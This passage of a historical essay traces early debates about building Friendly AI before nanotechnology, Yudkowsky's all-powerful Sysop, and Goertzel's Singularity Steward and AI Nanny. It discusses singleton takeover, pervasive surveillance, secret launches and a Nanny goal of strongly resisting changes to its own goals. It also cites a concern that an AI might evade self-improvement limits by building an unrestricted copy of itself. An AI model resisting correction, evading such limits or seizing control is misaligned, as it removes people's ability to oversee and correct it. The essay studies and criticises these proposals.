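The plan also called for some people to survive in space stations designed in advance if nanotechnology came first. His preferred fallback was to design a "brute force" AI beforehand and run it on the first nanocomputers, where enormous searches would make up for its lack of intelligence. In 1999 he feared nanotechnology so much more than a badly made AI that he was willing to use the method he later warned Hibbard about.

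### Why the order matters

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) made the argument most fully. He thought AI was intrinsically safer than nanotechnology, but said this was irrelevant. He concluded that people should face the AI problem first, because a safe AI would greatly reduce the danger from nanotechnology, while safe nanotechnology would do much less about the danger from AI. He added that AI was the only one of the dangerous technologies that its makers could give a conscience. Even AIs of roughly human ability, he argued, could work enthusiastically on defences and refuse to design weapons.

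The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached the same conclusion in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper he had presented at a Foresight gathering and announced to the Extropians list in May 2001. He accepted that superintelligence was dangerous too, but thought that humanity would have to face those dangers eventually. If superintelligence came early, it could advise governments and speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, and might make matters worse, since nanocomputers would make it easier for careless people to build powerful AIs.

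Bostrom calls this general approach differential technological development. It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Supporters do not have to block any technology forever, as Joy wanted to, because they are trying to change only the order in which technologies arrive.

Yudkowsky relied almost entirely on the second half of the approach. He argued that a ban needs wide political support before it has any effect, whereas a few people can begin speeding up a technology at once, and each additional supporter helps. Like More, he doubted that humanity was united enough to give up AI. He also thought people were bad at comparing risks. Someone might reject a plan with a fixed 20 per cent risk of extinction but accept one with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance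 of facing a 90 per cent risk, because it offered some hope of complete safety. The total risk under the second plan is about 86 per cent.

He also did not want to wait for better ideas about safety, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. More computing power makes an AI easier to build, but not obviously easier to make benevolent. In 2001 only a brilliant researcher could hope to create an AI, and he expected such a person to be clever enough to make it Friendly. With far more powerful computers, any good programmer might create one, and eventually somebody might do it by accident. He therefore wanted a Friendly AI built soon after computers first became powerful enough to run one.

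This argument rests on the same doubtful assumption as his advice to trust the engineer: that anyone who can build an AI can also make it safe. If an AI's makers can get useful results by trial and error long before they understand its goals, the early period is not safer, and hurrying through it gains nothing.

He expected programmers to spend less than a tenth as many hours on making the AI Friendly as on building the rest of it, so a careful project would not fall far behind a careless one. He made an exception for very powerful computers, on which people could evolve an AI instead of designing it. Safety would then take up much of the programmers' time, and a team that skipped it would win. He wrote that humanity might survive a race between ten leading projects of that kind, "but not a hundred".

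### A worked example

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose that somebody will eventually build both AI and nanotechnology. Suppose also that an AI built today has a 40 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and that nanotechnology has a 30 per cent chance, which falls to 3 per cent once a Friendly AI exists to provide defences.

If AI comes first, humanity has to survive the AI and then the small remaining danger from nanotechnology:

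0.60 × 0.97 = 58 per cent

If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it without help and then survive the AI:

0.70 × 0.60 = 42 per cent

Building AI first is clearly better, even though AI is the more dangerous of the two technologies. The size of the AI risk doesn't affect the choice as long as it is the same in either order. If AI had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone, both orders would be terrible, but building AI first would still be better, because humanity has to take that risk at some point and only an AI built first could protect people from the other technology.

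Waiting becomes the better choice if researchers use the extra time to cut the AI risk from 40 per cent to below about 17 per cent. Going first also loses its advantage if the race pushes the AI risk above about 57 per cent, when a patient project would have kept it at 40.

The danger from nanotechnology matters even more. The table is based on a fixed AI risk of 40 per cent and the assumption that a Friendly AI always removes nine-tenths of the nanotechnology risk.

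| Nanotechnology risk without a Friendly AI | Survival if AI comes first | Survival if nanotechnology comes first | Waiting wins if AI risk falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 58% | 42% | 17% |
| 10% | 59% | 54% | 34% |
| 3% | 60% | 58% | 38% |

In the last row, even a small improvement in AI safety is worth waiting for. Yudkowsky's case for speed therefore depends on nanotechnology being both very dangerous and close. Brown doubted this in 1998, arguing that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the rest. Nobody has built an assembler since, so Brown's estimate looks much better than Yudkowsky's.

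The example also assumes that somebody will build a superhuman AI no matter what people do. If people could prevent that permanently, humanity would face only nanotechnology and have a 70 per cent chance of surviving, which is better than either order in the first row. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both thought this was impossible, so their argument would not work against someone who believed a lasting ban on AI was possible.

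### How safe the AI had to be

Yudkowsky did not think a project should launch its AI merely because it was ahead. Ideally, the AI would be so obviously benevolent that people would trust it more than any human being, even if they could already upload humans. The AI would prove itself in "wisdom tournaments" by working out what it would have done with half its mind missing, with false information, or with an added desire to kill. If it still chose well in tests that "would have broken Gandhi", it was probably safe.

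He also described a lower standard for when time was short. The project should compare its current AI with the somewhat safer one it could launch tomorrow, or with an uploaded human. It could go ahead if the difference in risk was small compared with the risk that military nanotechnology, biological warfare or somebody else's unfriendly AI would destroy the world in the meantime.

Suppose that another year of work would cut the chance that the AI kills everyone from 10 per cent to 8, and that other dangers have a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity during that year. If a successful AI removes those dangers, launching now gives a 90 per cent chance of survival. Waiting gives 0.95 × 0.92, or about 87 per cent, so the project should launch now.

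The reasoning is sound if the estimates are right, but the people making them would be the ones who wanted to launch. They might forgive the faults of their own AI, which they would know well, and they could only guess at what foreign armies and rival laboratories were doing. Anyone who exaggerated the outside danger would launch too soon. Two projects that feared each other could both pass the test for launching because each counted the other's AI as a reason to hurry.

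The race also limited a safeguard he called a "controlled ascent". The AI would count its own improvements, and if it made about fifty days' worth of improvements that its programmers hadn't checked, it would stop improving itself and ask for guidance. He recommended this even for primitive self-improving programs because it was simple to add. But he advised keeping the pause short compared with the project's lead over its rivals, so projects with the smallest leads would have the least time for checking.

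Yudkowsky and his colleagues doubted that anyone could restrain a superintelligence from outside, so they concentrated on its goals. In his design, the AI treats benevolence as something in the world that it has to learn about, and takes the programmers' statements as evidence rather than commands. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI learns that what a person types can differ from what they mean. Later it learns that what people mean can also be mistaken. Eventually it should absorb how people arrive at moral judgements and improve on its programmers' conclusions.

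Yudkowsky wanted the result to belong to humanity, not to its programmers. The AI would look for what all human beings have in common. Their selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each person favours somebody different, but their wishes for everyone's good would reinforce each other like the light waves in a laser. This answers the worry that programmers would copy their own opinions into the AI, but only if the moral views people hold sincerely would also converge. Yudkowsky expected many people to disagree with him about whether pain and death have any value, and he thought they were wrong.

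### The Sysop

Yudkowsky thought a successful Friendly AI would probably become a Sysop, short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer. An operating system lets many programs share a computer and stops them from overwriting one another. The Sysop would manage all the matter in the Solar System in the same way. Yudkowsky called the Sysop "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself".

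He imagined that the AI would first develop nanotechnology by the fastest route available and use it to extend its own powers. It would then spread tiny machines across the Earth. Every living person could choose between staying on Earth and moving into a computer with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. People could also stay for a while before deciding.

There would be few rules. Nobody could kill another person, take more than their share of resources, or upload or upgrade anyone against their will. Nobody could create a conscious being to torment it, even on a home computer. Everything else would be allowed, and the Sysop would help people do it, including by making them superintelligent if they asked. People who preferred to remain ordinary humans with twentieth-century technology would keep their rights too. He called them "pedestrians", because drivers may be faster than pedestrians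 but still aren't allowed to run them over.

The Sysop would stop weapons from working by controlling what matter could do. People could shape the material they owned into anything they liked, but if someone tried to make a laser and aim it at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail, much like an "illegal operation" on a computer. Nobody would need to arrest the owner or fight a war. A replicator would fail for the same reason. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like "a child's fantasy", and offered it only to show that a very powerful guardian need not be intrusive.

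The Sysop would still have to watch everything, and far more closely than Drexler's active shields or Hughes's agencies would. To recognise every possible way of hurting someone, it would have to understand what each person was doing with each piece of matter. People might never notice it, but they would have no privacy from it.

### Why one guardian

Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* describes a future in which uploaded people live in many independent communities at peace with each other. One of Yudkowsky's two objections to this as a plan was that if every new superintelligence governed its own community, sooner or later one of them would be an aggressor and would swallow everyone who lacked a perfect defence. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new superintelligence had a 1 per cent chance of being an aggressor, for example, the chance of at least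 one aggressor among a hundred would be about 63 per cent.

His other objection is that if defence is perfect, a cruel ruler could create trillions of conscious beings and torture them, and nobody could intervene. A Sysop underneath all the communities would prevent both outcomes. In a September 2001 message about grey goo from outside the Solar System, Yudkowsky added that one superintelligence should defend people at least as well as a group of superintelligences, because it could imitate the group if that worked better.

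The Sysop is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order that can prevent threats to its own rule. A world government strong enough to stop every rival would also be a singleton, and a dictatorship might be one too. The term covers any such arrangement of power, whether or not the ruler is good.

Yudkowsky regarded the Sysop as a prediction about what a benevolent AI would decide, given certain facts, rather than a choice for the programmers to make. If somebody showed that many independent powers could live together safely, or that people would suffer more from resenting a Sysop than from the evils it prevented, the AI should choose something else. This made the plan more flexible but harder to judge, because supporters had to approve the AI before they knew what kind of government it would set up.

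### Trusting one being with everything

Brown objected to the idea of an all-powerful guardian. "I don't trust any single being with unlimited power," Brown wrote in the 1998 exchange. Brown thought humanity had a better chance if a large community of people entered the Singularity together, as near-equals who could restrain one another. Yudkowsky had asked whether Brown really trusted humans more than AIs, and said he might trust himself, Egan or one other list member, but would trust an AI over any of them.

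In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that people abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did so. An AI would have no such ancestors, he thought, and would want power only if power served its goals. He therefore saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not acquire as much power as it could, as fast as it could.

This is a fair reply to the fear that power would corrupt the AI, but Brown's community would also guard against ordinary mistakes. A program with no lust for power could still have a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people, and others could correct it only while they were strong enough to resist it. Yudkowsky believed that a well-made AI would find and remove its own errors, but a fault in the part of its mind that judges what is an error might prevent it from recognising them. Brown's alternative also has a serious weakness, since near-equals can restrain each other only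 if none of them can win by striking first, and Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology would make such a win possible.

In June 2002 Leitl told Yudkowsky that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil", however good the ruler. He argued that moral rules are a temporary agreement that people keep adapting, and that a power that enforced a fixed version would bring society to a standstill. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would learn how people improve their morals rather than a fixed set of rules. He saw no moral difference between a gun that won't fire at a person and a law that threatens the shooter with prison, except that the law causes more fear and pain. He agreed that reaching into people's minds to stop bad thoughts would be "entirely evil".

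Another difference is that people can break a law, and their disobedience sometimes persuades everyone else that it is unjust. Those who hid escaped slaves in the United States were breaking federal law. Under a Sysop, people could argue against a rule but never defy it, so a mistaken rule might last longer. This matters little for a rule against murder, but much more for rules about fair shares or what counts as a conscious being.

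On the SL4 list, Jeff Bone complained in December 2001 that nobody could define the "most perfect universe" in a way that everyone would accept. Bone argued that safety and liberty conflict, as Americans had been finding out since the attacks of 11 September, and that uploaded people might find present-day worries about physical danger quaint. Bone also doubted that any guardian could remove all risk. One actuary calculated that a person safe from disease, old age and violence would still die in an accident after about 600 years on average.

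Brian Atkins replied that a Sysop would be worth having even if it prevented only 10 per cent of bad events. He added that the Institute was trying to build a mind with a low risk of being unfriendly, not a Sysop, and that if this mind stayed Friendly it would not choose to become something "not worth the risks". Bone called this a tautology, and the reply does avoid the problem, because it promises good behaviour on the condition that the AI is good. Bone still called the project "the best shot we've got today" and wanted it to succeed until somebody had a better plan.

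By mid-2002 Yudkowsky regretted having raised the subject of the Sysop. He told Leitl that he had stopped discussing it because it distracted people from the basic principles of Friendly AI. He wrote that a Friendly AI need not become a singleton, but its makers had to design it so that it could safely serve as one. Critics therefore still had reason to care about the Sysop, since any fault that would make it a tyrant would also be a fault in the AI the Institute hoped to launch. Goertzel later tried to limit the danger by giving his guardian, the AI Nanny, a narrower task.

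The plan also left most of humanity without a say. In 2001 Yudkowsky considered what a project should do if its AI suddenly began a hard takeoff when the news might cause a worldwide panic. He wanted the project to call the Institute's specialist in Friendly AI, and the specialist to tell nobody else, "including me". If the danger was real and the AI was safe, secrecy might save lives. But only the few people who knew could judge whether the AI was safe, and everyone else would learn of the decision too late to object.

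### Tiny chances of enormous gains

A satirist later took the argument for racing to an absurd conclusion. The satirist reasoned that if the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> lives, even one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of saving it would be worth a trillion lives today. Since a good charity can save a life for about 3,000 dollars, donors should be willing to spend three quadrillion dollars on building a benevolent AI before the nanobots arrive. The satirist then claimed to have at least one chance in 10<sup>48</sup> of building the AI within twenty years, and asked for a million dollars a year. By the same arithmetic, that chance is worth 10,000 lives, or 30 million dollars, which is more than the 20 million dollars requested over the twenty years.

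The joke works because nobody can show that such a tiny probability is wrong, and because the same calculation would justify funding any rival who asked with equal confidence. It could even justify paying someone to stop the project, since a failed AI might destroy the same 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

This objection is less damaging to Yudkowsky's original case, which did not depend on tiny probabilities. In 1999 he gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. In July of that year he called 10 per cent an "extremely pessimistic" estimate of the chance that AIs would be benevolent. If such figures were right, anyone who cared about the people already alive would have reason to act. But he had not based them on measurements, and he used them to decide how much danger a project could impose on everyone else. *The Plan to Singularity* included a formula for choosing between actions by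 multiplying the probability of each future by its value. Yudkowsky admitted there that he had never done the arithmetic, because rough estimates were enough to make the choice clear.

### Yudkowsky's account of his own recklessness

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he had been badly wrong. Late in 2002 he had realised that the AI designs he proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone if they had worked at all. He had never been close to running such a program, but he refused to take comfort in that because he had fully intended to build one.

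He had known in theory that his project might fail. In 2001 he was already writing about Friendly AI and offering careful reasons for accepting some risk. But he compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen and still doesn't wear a seat belt. He had grown up believing that technology led to a good future, and the possibility of destroying that future had never seemed real to him. He wrote that he finally understood that "Nature was allowed to kill me", even if he followed the rules of science, meant well and had excellent arguments.

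He also saw that he had been judging his project against its rivals. Even the most careful AI project can kill everyone, because an unsafe design does not become safe when the others are worse. This undermines the test he had proposed in 2001, which allowed a project to launch a doubtful AI if the outside dangers were great enough. He now thought he should have refused to go ahead until he knew the AI was safe. In practice this meant admitting that he was not ready to write code, which he said greatly lowered a person's status among AI researchers. He suspected that many of them feared losing the race more vividly than making a fatal mistake.

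Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, disagreed in the discussion that followed. He argued that Yudkowsky's small group was tackling a harder problem than its competitors while allowing itself fewer methods, so it would probably not finish first, in which case its work would have little effect on the future. Legg preferred to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible, since that was likely to be the one that mattered. He would rather somebody switched on a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one that almost certainly would.

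Yudkowsky answered that researchers have to stop thinking about their rivals and time pressure before they can see what the problem requires. That is good advice for designing an AI, but it does not answer Legg's point about who finishes first. The original plan was to protect people by building a Friendly AI before anything worse arrived. Once Yudkowsky stopped racing, his work could protect people only if whoever finished first used it or if somebody else slowed the race down.

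## Building a limited AI guardian to delay the Singularity

Ben Goertzel suggested building an AI to delay the Singularity. It would be clever enough to stop people from making molecular assemblers, plagues or a runaway AI, but it would not improve itself to the point where nobody could predict it. He never liked the idea much. In 2000 he dismissed a related scheme as unworkable, in 2004 he treated a guardian AI as a fallback, and by 2011 he thought it might be humanity's best path.

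In 2000 Goertzel had little fear of what AIs themselves would want. In a message that Brian Atkins passed on during the argument with Leitl, he reasoned that AIs on the internet would thrive by being useful to people rather than grow up among predators and prey, so they would have no inbuilt urge to attack. He worried more about "evil humans using AI in evil ways". He dismissed a global authority over such programs, and admitted that his alternative, having compassionate programs shun selfish ones, would sometimes punish harmless programs that looked selfish. A guardian for the whole world would face both difficulties on a larger scale, because it would need control over things that nobody owns and would have to tell dangerous people and programs from harmless ones.

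### Six responses to dangerous technology

By 2004 Goertzel was also looking for a way to survive assemblers and genetic engineering. In his essay that year, he listed six possible responses and judged how likely each was to succeed.

| Response | Goertzel's verdict |
|---|---|
| Renounce advanced technology, as Joy proposed | Very doubtful. Most people will not give up technologies they enjoy, and the few who do will not change the course of development. |
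| Change human culture and psychology so that fewer people want to destroy | Very doubtful. Violence, dishonesty and paranoia have biological roots. |
| Develop technical and cultural safeguards | Somewhat plausible, but only with a worldwide police state, which rebels might still evade. |
| Change the human brain, through genes or directly | One of the three likeliest to succeed, though many people would refuse. |
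| Build AIs less destructively irrational than people, and give them primary power over other dangerous technologies | One of the three likeliest. A small group could do it. |
| Build AIs smarter than people that do not improve themselves, and have them keep people from being destructive | One of the three likeliest. Research towards the Singularity could continue very slowly. |

Growing up among Marxists had left Goertzel pessimistic about perfecting humanity through education or politics. He also thought violent opponents of technology were more likely to force people to give it up, by wrecking civilisation, than the public was to give it up voluntarily. AI appealed to him, as it did to Yudkowsky, because a few people could build it and it would affect everyone, including those who disliked the idea.

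### The Singularity Steward

The last response on the list arose from Goertzel's view that safeguards could work only if a limited group kept the most advanced technology to itself and used it to watch everyone else. He accepted that this meant surveillance worthy of Orwell's Big Brother, but thought the watchers would need to control only actions that seriously threatened human survival, not everything people thought and did. He called such a watcher a Singularity Steward because it would guide humanity wisely towards the Singularity, or away from it if the result would probably be bad. He suspected that the job needed an AI because it required analysing enormous amounts of surveillance data.

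The Steward's goal would be to keep human life roughly as it is, apart from improvements such as longer lives and less hunger and disease. It would be significantly smarter than people, at least in some ways, but would make itself smarter only to meet an outside threat such as an alien invasion. It could also depend on people for its survival. Goertzel considered stability "a much easier problem" than designing an AI to lead human minds through the Singularity.

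Goertzel imagined that, at its best, this arrangement might let like-minded people live in small city-states, free from want and attack, and pursue mathematics, music and art as far as they liked. The Steward would work with selected scientists on the dangerous technologies, and would move towards the Singularity only if it and the vast majority of people agreed. He contrasted the Steward with the robots in Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, which value human happiness infinitely and human will not at all. A Steward could value free will at least as highly as happiness.

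At its worst, the Steward would be more intrusive than Yudkowsky's all-powerful Sysop. The Sysop could let someone build a weapon and then stop it from working. A weaker guardian could not control matter so closely, so it would have to intervene earlier, while the weapon was still an idea. Goertzel suggested that the Steward might scan brains worldwide for murderous thoughts and for thoughts about assemblers or self-modifying AI. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of AI researchers determined to launch the Singularity according to their own theories. Even Yudkowsky had ruled out such interference. Goertzel called it fascistic but thought it might be the best option available.

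Goertzel worried mainly about politics. He thought a power bloc would most likely build a Steward for its own purposes, and he found it hard to estimate the chance that such a bloc would use it to create a utopia. He thought this might be avoided if the world's politics first became more rational and ethical, or if a small group with good intentions built the Steward, perhaps scientists from several countries or a team inside the United Nations. He hoped that a "Global Brain", an AI that gathered everyone's thoughts and combined them into better ones, might help with the politics and also serve as the Steward. But building one would also take a well-funded group with unusually good intentions, so people would still have to trust its builders.

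### Joy, growth and choice

Goertzel summed up the decision as "AI Buddha versus AI Big Brother", and he preferred the Buddha. It would improve itself without limit while following Voluntary Joyous Growth, his principle of maximising happiness, growth and choice. An AI that maximised only happiness might fill the universe with endless, mindless ecstasy, so he added growth, meaning an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But an AI that valued only happiness and growth might replace human beings, who are not especially happy, with something better. He added choice so that people's wishes about their own future would count.

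When two beings wanted incompatible things, the AI would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth, so people might often lose to faster and happier minds. Goertzel accepted this, and doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living on Earth as they do now. He hoped to persuade the public that the rewards were worth the risk, which he considered more ethical than lying about it or going ahead against most people's will.

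Goertzel also made a technical argument that an AI that repeatedly rewrites itself may lose its original goals. He expected a specific rule such as "Be nice to humans" to disappear, and he thought Yudkowsky's complicated ideal of humane values was little more likely to last. An abstract principle, he thought, might survive. He had no experiments to support this, and he wanted to test it on simple self-modifying programs. Even if he was right, an AI could keep the wording of a principle while changing its meaning, which is easier when the principle is vague.

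The same kind of research would decide between the two plans. Scientists would study AIs below human level as quickly as they safely could and explain the results to the public. If self-improving AIs seemed likely to turn into megalomaniacs, people should build the Steward. If the risk looked acceptable compared with the other dangers, they should build the self-improving AI as fast as possible. This is a reasonable way to choose, provided that small AIs are a good guide to large ones. Goertzel conceded that they would be a limited guide, because a true Singularity would overturn earlier expectations.

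### From Steward to AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) made the guardian his leading candidate rather than a fallback. He explained that he had moved "gradually and reluctantly" towards it because every alternative looked worse. He doubted that anyone could enforce Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment without a guardian, and he thought Joy's broader version would only give China and Russia an opportunity. In his view, nobody had any idea how to build Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. He compared the guardian to government, which he also disliked but thought necessary. He would not have written the article at 22, he said, but by 44 he had accepted that the universe did not conform to his ideals.

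He chose the name AI Nanny because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. Its general intelligence would be only "somewhat above the human level", although he put the gap at roughly the distance between humans and apes. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems, both online and in the physical world. It would control a huge force of robots, with links to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems in homes and other buildings. It would choose whatever actions it calculated would best serve a set of goals that its programmers had given it:

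- It should strongly resist changing these goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It should hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- It should help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things such as food, water, housing and computers.
- It should prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals.
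- It should strongly resist doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
- It should be open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel considered the objection that the Nanny might fail to notice someone building an AI smarter than the Nanny. In response, he asked readers to imagine an intelligent person supervising the projects of a roomful of chimpanzees. The comparison is reassuring about the Nanny's ability to control people, but it also means that they would have little control over it, just as apes cannot check human plans for mistakes or decide whether they live in forests or zoos.

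Unlike the Steward, the Nanny has a date for giving up power. Goertzel had suggested that the Steward could need people to survive, but the Nanny might not, because it would have its own robots and factories. His journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) also considered a Nanny with no time limit, which would hold the Singularity back forever. He was replying to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had suggested that if no Singularity came within a few centuries, the most likely reason was that people or human-level AIs had abandoned the attempt. Goertzel offered the Nanny as one plausible way this might happen.

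### What the delay would buy

Goertzel wanted to use the delay for research into a safe Singularity. He expected Friendly AI to need astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, whereas human-level AI, assemblers and artificial organisms might arrive through a series of moderate breakthroughs and ordinary engineering. If nobody interfered, the dangerous inventions would therefore come before the knowledge needed to survive them. The Nanny would hold them back until researchers had that knowledge. The plan was Bostrom's differential technological development, enforced by an AI. It relied on slowing dangerous work, the half of Bostrom's approach that Yudkowsky had given up on.

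The plan also avoids much of the moral harm that Max More saw in relinquishment, because the Nanny would work to abolish disease and involuntary death while it delayed the Singularity. But curing ageing may require much of the same biological knowledge as engineering a plague, so the Nanny would have to do such research itself or closely monitor the people doing it.

How AI research would proceed is less clear. People would eventually have to build a self-improving AI to learn how one behaves, but the Nanny's goals require it to prevent technologies that threaten its control. The 2004 essay dealt with this by letting selected scientists experiment alongside the Steward. The 2011 list contains no such exception, and without one, people could test very little of their thinking during the 200 years. Adding an exception would allow the most dangerous experiments to continue, though under far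 better supervision than before.

Goertzel admitted that he chose 200 years for convenience. If researchers had no answer by then, people could launch the Nanny again, perhaps with a better rule for when it should step down. If they found the answer after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, and he recommended patience. His list of goals is more flexible, since it requires the Nanny to hand over *within* 200 years. An early handover would be possible, but the Nanny would need some way to recognise that the problem was solved. A fixed date avoids that judgement, but it forces people to hand over on that day whether or not they are ready.

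### Whether a guardian is easier to build than a Friendly AI

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, agreed at the outset that humanity was on a risky course. The Singularity Institute's quarrel with the Nanny was mainly about whether it would be any easier to build than a Friendly AI. Goertzel based his case on five premises:

1. Nobody can halt the advance of technology.
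2. The advance lets people do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and money.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technologies is undesirable.

If the fourth premise is false, a group able to build a safe Nanny could build a Friendly AI and skip the 200 years.

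Goertzel thought an AI Nanny would be easier to build than a Friendly AI because it would leave its own design mostly alone. A Friendly AI has to keep its goals while it redesigns itself into something far beyond human understanding, which he thought raised "very thorny" philosophical and engineering problems. The Nanny would still be a very large and difficult engineering project, but he thought people could finish it in a couple of decades if they worked as hard on it as they had on the atomic bomb.

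Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute disagreed. According to the entry on Nanny AI at LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, they argued that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. The Nanny's list of goals strongly supports their argument. To obey the rule about majorities, it must predict what billions of people would think of an action if they knew about it, and decide what counts as knowing. To prevent dangerous technologies without crippling harmless ones, it must understand what people value about their lives. Yudkowsky's problem of the tiny smiling mannequins applies here too, because an AI that can run the world's robots could do great harm with a badly defined goal even if it were not superintelligent.

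Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, surveyed the proposals in the field and came to a similar conclusion. Kaj Sotala worked at Muehlhauser's institute, by then called MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. They thought the Nanny had promise, but they could not tell whether its goals would be easier to define than those of an AI free to act as it liked, and they left it out of the proposals they considered most worth pursuing. They also doubted that designers could just tell an AI not to improve itself, because it might treat the restriction as an obstacle to its goals, or build an unrestricted copy of itself even if it sincerely wanted to respect the limit. They thought such limits could help to control less sophisticated AIs. A very cautious Nanny might count as one of these, but one as far above people in intelligence as people are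 above apes probably would not.

Building the Nanny avoids one hard problem, which is keeping an AI's goals fixed through unlimited self-improvement. Goertzel thought this was the hardest part of Friendly AI, so he believed that avoiding it made the task far easier. Someone who finds it just as hard to state the right goals, or to make an AI adopt them, will think it helps only modestly. Goertzel said the difficulty of turning an AI into a Nanny depended on the AI's design. It would be manageable in a system with explicitly written goals, such as his own open-source project OpenCog, but might be serious in one that imitated the brain and that its designers only partly understood. Today's leading AIs are trained neural networks, which are much closer to the second kind.

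Michael Anissimov, also of the Singularity Institute, questioned Goertzel's certainty that he could design a working Nanny. One reader of *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* thought Anissimov was right to do so, but that Goertzel was probably right that building a Nanny would take less understanding than building a Friendly AI. Both points can be correct, since a Nanny could be easier to build than a Friendly AI and still be beyond anyone's ability.

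How safe the Nanny has to be depends on the alternative. Suppose a Friendly AI attempted today would have a 10 per cent chance of turning out well, two centuries of study would raise this to 60 per cent, and a faulty Nanny would be fatal. The Nanny is then worth building if it has more than about a 17 per cent chance of working, because 0.17 × 0.60 is roughly 10 per cent. But if Muehlhauser and Salamon are right that people who cannot build a Friendly AI cannot build a safe Nanny either, the Nanny's chance of working would also be about 10 per cent. Building it would then lower the chance of a good outcome from 10 per cent to 6 per cent.

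A careless project might also build a self-improving AI before the Nanny was ready. In 2011 Goertzel found it "wholly implausible" that a Nanny could be harder to build than a self-improving AI that stayed Friendly. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, however, he and his colleague Joel Pitt later acknowledged that a dramatically self-improving AI might be easier to build than a Nanny. The two statements are compatible because the later one was not limited to AI that stayed Friendly. Together they suggest that an unsafe AI might be easier to build than either a Nanny or a Friendly self-improving AI. One reader of the 2011 article raised the same problem, calling the plan "too slow".

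### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel and the Singularity Institute also disagreed about what would happen if nobody built a guardian. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the Institute's central fear, so he put one together himself. It went roughly like this:

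1. Somebody builds an advanced AI without a design that is provably Friendly.
2. The AI probably goes through a hard takeoff.
3. Most possible minds do not share the complex and fragile values of human beings, so the resulting superhuman AI probably does not share them either.
4. Such an AI has no reason to make people happy or to keep them around.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted the premises, but he did not accept them.

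After Bostrom published a book on superintelligence, Goertzel (2015) explained why at greater length in *Superintelligence*. He accused Bostrom of presenting the same idea more soberly without making it any stronger. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. Goertzel replied that the laws of thermodynamics also allow, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken that admires Chairman Mao. He argued that the likely minds matter, and that an AI people have designed and taught is not a random choice from all possible minds, nor are its descendants. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky had shown that disaster was possible but had written as though it were probable.

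Goertzel was right that counting possible minds is a poor guide to the minds people will actually make. But people may fail to make the minds they intend, and Goertzel's own opinions give some reason to expect this. He agreed that an AI free to modify itself would very likely drift away from its original human-friendly goals, and he partly agreed that it would end up with goals that had little in common with human values. His main disagreement was over whether it would then destroy people. He suggested that it might leave them alone and go off to some playground that humans cannot detect. That is possible, but nobody has any evidence for it, and people would not want to depend on it.

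Goertzel's optimism also weakens his case for the Nanny. If a Friendly AI attempted today had a 50 per cent chance of success instead of 10, and everything else in the earlier example stayed the same, the Nanny would need more than an 83 per cent chance of working to be worth building. People who accept the Scary Idea have the strongest reason both to want a delay and to distrust the machine that would impose it. Goertzel avoided this difficulty by pointing to the dangers of other technologies. He thought the odds of AI killing everyone were "not that high", and the odds of AI protecting people from terrorists with advanced weapons "pretty high". His argument therefore depends, as Yudkowsky's had in 1999, on nanotechnology or engineered disease becoming a grave danger soon.

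Goertzel defended the Nanny in the same review. He conceded that it would be "a kind of 'police state'", but said it would be temporary and compassionate, abolish scarcity and steadily prepare for a good Singularity. He also thought something like it might emerge on its own from the AI tools people were using to watch each other across the internet. But he undermined the idea elsewhere in the review. The Nanny's safety depends on a very intelligent machine keeping the same goals for 200 years, and Goertzel wrote that real AIs are guided by their formal goals but not rigidly driven by them, and that intelligence will open up new paths "however much we try to constrain" it.

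### Who would install it

When critics objected that a Nanny would need a world government, Goertzel answered "yes it would … sort of". Either the most powerful countries would have to cooperate more closely, or somebody would have to install the Nanny without asking anyone else. He hoped cooperation would become easier once world leaders understood the dangers.

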